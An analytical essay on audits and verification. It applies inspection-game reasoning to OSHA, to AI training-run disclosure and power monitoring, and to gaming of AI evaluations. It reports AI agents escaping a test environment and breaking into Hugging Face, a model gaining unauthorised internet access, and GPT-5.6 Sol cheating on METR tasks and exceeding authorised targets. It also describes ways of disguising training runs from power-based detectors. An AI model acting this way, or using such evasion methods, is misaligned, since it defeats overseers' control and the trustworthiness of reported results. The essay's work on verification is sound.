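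OSHA's inspectors probably faced less of this pressure, because employers didn't know that the cut-off was $40,000. An employer who knew this and faced a $41,000 penalty would have had a strong reason to negotiate a small reduction. A regulator that publishes its cut-off could have an independent team repeat some inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and compare the grades.

### What silence reveals

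Most employers never appear in an OSHA press release. A plant may be absent because it passed its inspection, received a penalty below the cut-off for a press release, or was never inspected. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and may also reflect how the inspector did the job.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models what a firm learns about its inspector over time. A "constrained" inspector, for example one that lacks staff, audits only at a low fixed rate. A "functioning" inspector can raise the chance of an audit by trying harder, though even its best effort sometimes fails to produce one. The firm doesn't know which kind it faces. Some firms always comply, and the others comply only when it is in their interest.

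In each period there is either no audit, a clean audit or a detected violation. A detected violation ends the relationship, as when a regulator withdraws a licence. A clean audit doesn't prove compliance, because audits sometimes miss violations.

In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one 80% of the time if it makes its best effort. An audit finds 90% of violations. A caught firm loses four times what it would have gained, the same ratio as in the basic game, so the deterrence threshold is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. The firm initially thinks the two kinds of inspector are equally likely. The table shows how its beliefs change if it assumes that a functioning inspector always makes its best effort.

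| Record so far | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit next period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 41% |
| One period without an audit | 83% | 15% |
| Two periods without an audit | 96% | 5% |
| Two periods without an audit, then a clean audit | 38% | 51% |

The beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. A constrained inspector fails to audit 98% of the time and a functioning one 20% of the time, so each period without an audit multiplies the odds of a constrained inspector by 98/20, or 4.9. A clean audit divides those odds by 40, because a functioning inspector is 40 times as likely to carry one out.

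After one silent period, the expected audit rate is already below the threshold, so a firm that considers only its immediate gain violates. A functioning inspector expects this and tries as hard as it can to audit, but the firm can't see the effort. If the attempt fails, the firm sees another period without an audit and becomes more confident that none is coming. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. Every firm willing to violate does so, and every functioning inspector makes its best effort, yet firms expect too few audits to be deterred. The inspector's capability hasn't changed, but greater willingness to audit doesn't help until an audit takes place.

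Firms that care about the future are harder to trap, because they would lose all their later gains if a violation were detected. Lukyanov proves that a long enough silence will still trap them, provided they give the future somewhat less weight than the present and initially seem unlikely to be honest. In his example, if both sides value next period's payoff at 90% of this period's, the proof guarantees the trap only after 575 silent periods. The trap could begin much sooner, but the model doesn't predict when. The model also fits OSHA poorly in one respect, since an employer that pays an OSHA fine usually stays in business.

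A higher minimum audit rate makes a silent period less damaging. Suppose a constrained inspector audits 10% of the time instead of 2%, and a functioning one 72% instead of 80%. The initial expected rate is still 41%, but one silent period now lowers it to 25%, which is above the threshold. Whether this arrangement costs the same depends on how expensive it is to support a constrained inspector compared with a functioning one.

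All of this assumes that the record distinguishes a clean audit from no audit. The firm knows whether an inspector came, but workers and customers may know only about published violations. If every firm complies, a list of violations stays empty whether the inspector is functioning or constrained, so a reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the inspector is constrained will still think so no matter how long the list stays empty. If the record includes clean audits, a single one lowers that estimate to about 2%.

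OSHA's public database includes inspections that found no violations, but few workers are likely to search it, and OSHA's press releases covered only large penalties. A dated grade card in a restaurant window shows customers the result of a clean inspection. Even if almost every restaurant gets an A, the card still tells customers that an inspection took place.

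## AI training runs: disclosed computation and undisclosed work

A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model, and a large one uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Outsiders can see where this happens because data centres of that size show up in satellite images and draw a lot of electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that locating a data centre is much easier than working out what its owner does with it. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one, so the building and its electricity use don't show whether a training run took place, what it was for, or what safeguards the company applied during it.

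The finished model is also visible if the company releases it. But companies keep some models internal, and outsiders can learn little about a released model's history from its behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with a dangerous request. Its developer may have built weak safeguards, or someone may have removed good ones through further training. Outsiders may want to know which happened, but they can't find out by testing the model.

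### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also keep a record of the computation, training time and energy used, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

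California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The largest of these developers must publish a safety framework (their rules for which safeguards each risk requires), and all of them must publish a report when they release a new model. The law doesn't require them to announce a training run or disclose how much computation it used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. The federal Executive Order 14110 also required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, from 2023 until its repeal in 2025.

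Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in a number format widely used for training. Ten thousand A100s running at full speed would pass the EU threshold in 37 days and California's in about a year.

Under all these laws, developers report their own computation, which others cannot observe directly, so the value of a notification depends partly on the penalty for lying. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a large training run, described by Baker and colleagues as a billion-dollar-scale undertaking.

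### The training pauses of 2026

None of these laws required OpenAI or Anthropic to announce the pauses they made in 2026, so the public had only the companies' own accounts of them.

The first pause came after AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in.

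On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. RL is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold" while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI also said it had stopped research workloads in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and then decided case by case which could resume. Its September post *Path to Astra* says the hold on the largest run ended on 28 August.

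Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a similar account on 31 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported pausing its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, and outsiders had trouble establishing even when or why. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a news agency report, placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday, 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI later linked the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It also said that training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start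 of the pause on 20 September, five days before the agency's date.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought for 22 days that the models were still on hold, twice as long as the pause itself.

### What an outsider could check

An outsider could check almost nothing about the pauses. A company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, so its electricity use may not fall. OpenAI's August statement also allowed smaller-scale training to continue, so proof that some training was happening would not have contradicted it.

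Later releases don't show whether training really paused, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was 47 days after training resumed, but a finished model carries no public record of the days on which it was trained.

Some of what OpenAI said about its security work was easier to confirm. While testing its defences, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified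 the fixes.

There is still reason to think the pauses happened, because many employees would have known if the claims were false. If 300 people knew and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist, the truth would come out 26% of the time, which is above the 20% needed for deterrence in the basic game. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 10%. Colleagues influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but the example shows why a false claim is harder to maintain in a large organisation.

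Lying may also carry a penalty. California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models, or about how they manage those risks. The ban doesn't mention pauses, but it could cover a false claim to have paused training for safety. Anthropic has had more at stake since it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, because shareholders can sue over materially false statements.

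### Further claims since October

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next flagship model. The work had been due to start in November and will now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller-scale research was continuing. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. He also called for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new round of training. Such a law could create an official record of runs that companies now have no general duty to announce.

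OpenAI has instead disclosed a measure of how far its training has progressed. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. By OpenAI's figures, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (lower is better).

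Outsiders can't readily reproduce these figures, because OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own internal code. Exame also notes that developers use different data, and that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's ability without changing its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same, although post-training brought a lot of progress in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The disclosure gives rivals and regulators new information, but they still have to rely on OpenAI's report of something they can't observe.

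### Finding a training run in the power supply

A power meter outside the company's control could provide independent evidence of training. Large training runs proceed in steps. In each step, the chips compute at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle takes about a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls regularly. Serving users doesn't produce this pattern because the mix of requests keeps changing.

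Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this beat as it speeds up and slows down. They tested it on simulated data centres where one main job, either a training run or serving users, accounted for 90% of the peak computing power and small training jobs for the rest. From five minutes of readings, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When each reading averaged one second of power use, the detector found only about a third of the runs.

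They then simulated a company that knows how the detector works and tries to hide a run from it. Most of the eight kinds of disguise hardly helped. The strongest one they found hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a real run lasts much longer. With the false-alarm rate set at 0.1% per run, the detector flagged 44% of runs disguised this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

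In small-scale training, the strongest disguise took 93% more computation than undisguised training to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training to suit it. Another disguise took 267% more, and the detector caught every run that used it within six hours.

Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre, so all their detection rates come from simulations. Published measurements support their model of how training draws power, but they had to construct their own model of the power used in serving users. They measured the overhead of disguising training on an AI model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and disguises that work better or add less overhead may exist. Some legitimate computing also draws power in a regular pattern and could set off the detector.

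A meter of this kind would be much better at checking Anthropic's November 2026 statement than OpenAI's August claim. Anthropic described one very large run that hasn't started, while smaller research continues. The simulations tested something close to this, so a meter at the right site might reveal a false claim. OpenAI's claim is harder to check because the beat doesn't show which model a company is training or whether it plans to deploy that model. RL also spends much of its time generating answers, so it may look more like serving users than the training in the simulations did.

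### How much computation a meter can rule out

Legal thresholds depend on the amount of computation, which a power meter measures imprecisely. The energy used per operation varies with the kind of work, so the same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on A100 chips to estimate how much hidden computation power monitoring could miss. In the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. This estimate is deliberately cautious, but the paper also describes a workable schedule that hid at least 0.41 times capacity. If the auditor can rerun the declared work and the operator accepts several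 other restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059 times capacity.

At a site that could perform 10²⁷ operations over the period in question, the meter alone would, in the worst case, leave room for 1.16 × 10²⁷ hidden operations, more than ten times the California threshold. Adding all the restrictions would reduce that to 5.9 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but nearly six times the EU's. Even these limits hold only if nobody has tampered with the meter and the declared work really took place.

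### Monitoring a single chip

A sensor on an individual chip can provide more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to the operator's declared work, serving a model and sitting idle, and it raised an alarm whenever the current looked unlike that work. Earlier detectors were fitted to examples of model training, and their detection rate fell as low as 43% against a disguise missing from those examples.

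Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. An auditor would have to ignore most of them or find a way to combine them. The rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and served a model for only 28 minutes. The test used one small model, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, which might not be training.

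The detector also depends on a trustworthy recording of the declared work. If the recording leaves out a type of permitted work, the detector usually raises alarms almost constantly when that work runs, which alerts the auditor to the problem. If the recording is corrupt, the detector can miss hidden training and raise no alarms. The absence of alarms is then weak evidence of compliance, just as a plant's absence from OSHA's press releases was weak evidence of safety.

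One way to test the monitor is to run some training on purpose and see whether the monitor raises an alarm, much as the backchecks in Gujarat tested the auditors. In Kimpson's experiment, the working monitor flagged all of this training and one of the blind monitors flagged 0.17% of it. Other faulty monitors would have passed the test, so he recommends that the auditor also supervise the original recording.

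### When one route is unwatched

The table divides the basic inspection game's 20% threshold by each of these detection rates to show how much they matter. A check now means analysing a day of power readings from one site.

| How the developer hides the run | Detection probability | Checking rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| At a metered site, undisguised | about 1 | 20% |
| At a metered site, with the strongest disguise tested | 6/7 | 23% |
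| At an unmetered site, with one weak source of information | 0.1 | none suffices |
| At an unmetered site, with three independent weak sources | 0.27 | 74% |

One disguised run in seven escapes the meter, which raises the required checking rate by only about three percentage points. That figure assumes the disguise costs nothing. Suppose an undetected run gains the developer 2, as in the original example. If the extra computation for the disguise costs more than a seventh of that gain, it costs more than it saves in expected penalties, and a checking rate just above 20% is enough again. A disguise that takes 93% more computation is worthwhile at that rate only if the run gains about 6.5 times the normal cost of its computation. A developer might expect that much from a run that would put it ahead of every rival, but probably not from an ordinary one.

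Meters also make it easier for the auditor to keep checking, because a meter goes on recording at little extra cost even if it never detects a violation. This is concurrent monitoring, which checks the company while it acts, though someone still has to investigate the alarms.

An unmetered site is a much bigger problem. With a detection probability of 10%, even daily checks don't deter a violation there. Raising the detection probability at metered sites from 6/7 to 1 wouldn't change this, because the developer could use the unmetered site.

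Baker and colleagues make the general argument that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. In their account, an auditor has to establish that:

- a company's models and their outputs came from the computation it declared;
- those models have the properties the rules require;
- all use of known data centres is accounted for;
- nobody is using hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

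Power meters help mainly at known data centres. A company that wants to avoid being caught will break the rules where detection is least likely, so the whole regime's chance of catching it is the chance of detection there.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning leaves out small violations in several places that add up to a large one, which could make the regime weaker than its weakest part suggests. But a company may care about cost as well as detection, so the route with the lowest detection probability isn't always the most attractive. If preparing a secret site used up 1.2 of the gain of 2, checking 80% of the time would deter a run there even with a detection probability of 10%.

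They propose covering every part with several largely independent "layers" of evidence. The six layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the last row of the table, three independent sources that each find a hidden run 10% of the time find it 27% of the time together, which makes deterrence possible. If all three depended on the same informant, the combined figure would stay near 10%.

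Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make the chips. If governments gave them access, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A regime could also restrict the flow of data between small groups of chips, so that the chips could serve users but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods they examined to need years of development, and warn that a regime may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

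AI companies currently report on their own training runs, which are hidden from outsiders. A release or an accident sometimes gives outsiders a clue later, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Independent meters at known sites would let an auditor check part of these reports, provided that someone also tracked the chips elsewhere and was willing to act on a violation. Companies would also have to make claims that a measurement could disprove, such as "We will not start a large training run at this site before January" rather than "We have paused training of the models we intend to deploy."

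## AI evaluations: visible scores and hidden effort

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and developers usually publish the scores when they release a model. Readers can see the scores but not most of the choices behind them, such as how hard the developer tried to draw out an ability, how many versions of the model it tested, which software it connected the model to, and which results it left out. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the reports that accompany new models often give little detail about how developers got their results.

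A taxpayer always gains from reporting a lower income, but an AI developer may want a high score on some tests and a low score on others. A high score on a test of coding or reasoning helps to sell the model, while a high score on a test of dangerous abilities may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay the release. OpenAI advertised both kinds of result when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, and 0% on OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time.

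Evaluators' hidden effort matters most when the score is low. A high score obtained without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks it or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough to find it. They might try harder by giving the model better tools, allowing it more attempts, or training it not to refuse.

Suppose half of all new models have some dangerous ability, and a thorough test finds it 90% of the time and a cursory one 30% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is still 9% after a thorough test and 41% after a cursory one. A developer that ran either test could then truthfully publish the same statement, "Our tests did not find this ability." The thorough test costs more, and it has a 45% chance of producing a finding that could delay the release, compared with 15% for the cursory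 test. A developer that cares only about its release date has two reasons to choose the cursory test.

### One model, two scores on the same day

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published its results for Astra in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It used two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

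The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
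| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Anyone publishing a single score for Astra could truthfully have chosen any of these 12. The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

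ARC Prize considers both harnesses legitimate. The Standard harness compares different companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer made for it. But the two sets of scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which the gap between the models was 55 points rather than 92. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page now distinguishes between the harnesses.

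OpenAI had questioned the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

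This investigation was reasonable, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to do it. A developer would have less reason to check whether the harness caused a surprisingly low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because the low score would be good news. If the harness affected scores on such a test as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3, and a safety framework required extra safeguards above a score of 80%, the choice of harness would determine whether the safeguards applied.

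### Three ways to count cheating

Even when everyone agrees on the harness, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

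METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
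| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three, failing two and cheating on five. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, its success rate is 30%. The rate rises to 80% if cheating counts as success, or 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are too long for the model under METR's usual rule but not under the other two.

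None of the three ways to handle cheating attempts is neutral. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes treats a flaw in the test as skill at the task. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A developer would prefer the 270-hour figure when selling the model and the 11-hour figure when arguing that it was safe.

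METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its check on OpenAI relied partly on OpenAI's own reports. OpenAI also had the right to review the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

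The 11.3-hour estimate also depends on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which makes cheating easier to recognise. Someone with only the final answers might have produced a much higher estimate without realising it was inflated. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so a score can mislead even an honest developer.

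### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also improve its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose the versions are equally good, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single version's score would be right on average, but the highest of two would be about 6 points too high on average, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20. A developer that wanted a low score on a danger test could lower its score by the same amount by publishing the lowest result.

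Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors to its website ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten between January and March.

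Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Arena also said that it publishes results only for publicly available models. That doesn't prevent selection either if the developer sees the private scores before deciding which version to release.

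Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the effect. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues found larger gains in their simulations, but they report about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 versions in another. As Arena pointed out, the result depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose themselves. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for.

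The two sides disagree partly because real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If true quality also varies between versions, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 versions scores about 45 points above the average. About 36 of those points reflect better answers by the standards of Arena's voters, and the other 9 or so are luck that disappears with new votes.

Arena sees the 36 points as a benefit to users. The Decoder quotes the organisers as saying that if private testing helps models match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing." However, a rival that tests only one version will rank lower even if its models are just as good on average. The qualities that win votes on Arena may also be of limited use elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70% of a model's training examples with data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a related test,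 ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

The leaderboard's rules changed only partly after the dispute. Under the September 2025 policy of LMArena (later Arena), developers could still test several versions privately and receive the results in confidence. If a model had collected its votes before release, the organisers marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but readers still cannot see how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. If the versions were equally good, publishing the best of three would inflate the score by about 8 points instead of 20.

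### When the risk of an audit deters gaming

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored can change what the scorer sees. In most of this research, the only defence against a feature that is easy to fake is to give it less weight. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits as a second defence.

In the running example, a loan applicant needs a higher score to be accepted. The applicant can raise it enough by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by overstating assets, which costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss from getting caught is 0.1, and the applicant fakes. If it is 40%, the expected loss is 0.8, and the applicant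 earns the credential.

As in the basic inspection game, an audit deters gaming when *p*Δ ≥ *D*, where *p* is the detection probability, Δ is the difference between being accepted and being caught, and *D* is the saving from faking. In the example, *p* must be at least 0.4/2, or 20%.

In this model, the scorer also influences how much an applicant can gain from faking. If the lender doubles the weight on assets and the applicant's shortfall stays the same, the applicant needs to overstate assets by only half as much. Faking then costs 0.1 and saves 0.5, so the threshold rises to 25%. The scorer therefore needs to audit a feature more when it is heavily weighted and easy to fake.

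Ebrahimi and Franceschetti write about lenders and admissions offices, but the condition also applies to a developer choosing between thorough and cursory tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose thorough testing, with the safeguards it leads to, costs 0.9 and cursory testing costs 0.1. The saving is 0.8, so the threshold is 40% with the same payoffs for acceptance and detection. If a developer caught doing cursory tests lost its approval but faced no further penalty, Δ would fall to 1 and the threshold would double to 80%.

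An audit that deters gaming doesn't always produce honest effort. If honest improvement takes more effort than acceptance is worth, the applicant gives up. A developer could likewise stop publishing the score, unless someone required it to publish.

Audits can also punish honest parties. An auditor who re-ran ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness would get at most about 63% for Astra, and might wrongly accuse OpenAI of inventing the 99.9%. In the model, auditing beyond the deterrence threshold only produces more false accusations, without increasing compliance. A heavier penalty lets the auditor check less often but does more harm to anyone falsely accused. A scorer that doesn't bear this harm will therefore choose heavier penalties and fewer checks than would be best for everyone.

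These results all assume that the auditor commits to a plan and the audited party can see it. If the plan is hidden, the party responds to the detection probability it believes in. If it takes a 20% chance of detection to deter faking, an applicant who believes the chance is 10% will fake even if it is really 40%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a hidden plan deters no more gaming than a published one with the same expected cost, but they assume that the party never overestimates the detection probability. An applicant who overestimated it would be honest even if the auditor rarely checked. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti acknowledge that secrecy could help if the party dislikes not knowing the odds. If the auditor can't commit to a plan at all, the model becomes an ordinary inspection game.

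### Shading the numbers over many rounds

An auditor can publish how often it will check and still hide the dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates both arrangements. A company reports a performance figure in each of 12 half-yearly rounds, and an auditor checks some of the reports. The true figure drifts a little from round to round. When the auditor checks a report, it knows the true figure and flags the report if the reported figure differs from it by more than sampling error would normally produce.

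Besides an honest company, they simulated five that:

- add 5 percentage points to every figure;
- add 5 points only in rounds without an audit;
- make five estimates each time and report the highest;
- add 5 points and base the figure on 100 cases instead of 1,000 whenever the true figure is below 40%;
- report the true figure from two rounds earlier.

For three of these companies, the table shows the average number of rounds, over 30 simulations, before the auditor flagged a report. The company with the small sample started from a true figure of 30%, and the others from 50%.

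| Audit policy, with dates or rule disclosed | Adds 5 points every time | Adds 5 points only between audits | Adds 5 points and cuts the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | never | never |
| Every third round | 2 | never | never |
| Four rounds chosen at random | 1.3 | never | never |
| Every third round, also flagging samples under 500 | 2 | never | 2 |
| Two audits, then every round after a gap above 4 points | 4 | never | never |

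No policy caught the company that knew the audit dates and reported honestly on those dates. Escalating after a suspicious gap didn't help because the auditor never saw such a gap.

The small sample worked differently. With a true figure near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 cases and about 10 points for 100, so an extra 5 points is detectable with 1,000 cases but not with 100. The suspicious gap did trigger extra audits, but none could show that it was more than chance. Requiring at least 500 cases solved the problem, but it also flagged an honest company that had only 100 cases to report. A developer that ran a danger test with very few questions would get the same protection.

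The company that picked the highest of five estimates gained 4.5 points on average, for the same reason that private testing raises a leaderboard score. An auditor who checked every third round flagged that company after 2.7 rounds. Reporting old figures gained nothing on average because the true figure was as likely to rise as to fall, but it would help a company whose performance was steadily worsening.

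Burnat and Davidson then kept the four random dates private. A company that added 5 points every time was flagged after 1.3 rounds on average, as before. Another company guessed which four rounds the auditor would check, reported honestly in those and added 5 points in the other eight. The auditor caught it in all 30 simulations, after 2.1 rounds on average. To escape every audit, the company had to guess all four rounds correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

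These companies follow fixed rules, and the benchmark has no penalties or profits, so it can test which audits would detect a particular trick but not whether a company would find the trick worth trying. It also assumes that the auditor can learn the true figure. For a dangerous ability, the auditor may have to run better tests than the developer did to get close to that figure.

### Checks that make effort visible

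Re-running a test can reveal an invented score or an undisclosed choice of harness, provided the developer supplies the same model version and settings. For a test of dangerous abilities, the auditor also needs permission to try harder than the developer did, because repeating a cursory test may miss the same ability again. In the earlier example, a cursory test that found nothing left a 41% chance that the model had the ability. If an independent thorough test then also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%.

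Thorough testing takes time, and auditors can disclose how much they had. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, reported that it had four business days with Astra before release and had reduced the scope of its assessment. According to NPR, the voluntary disclosure standard it used says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Readers who know how short the testing was can give a negative result less weight.

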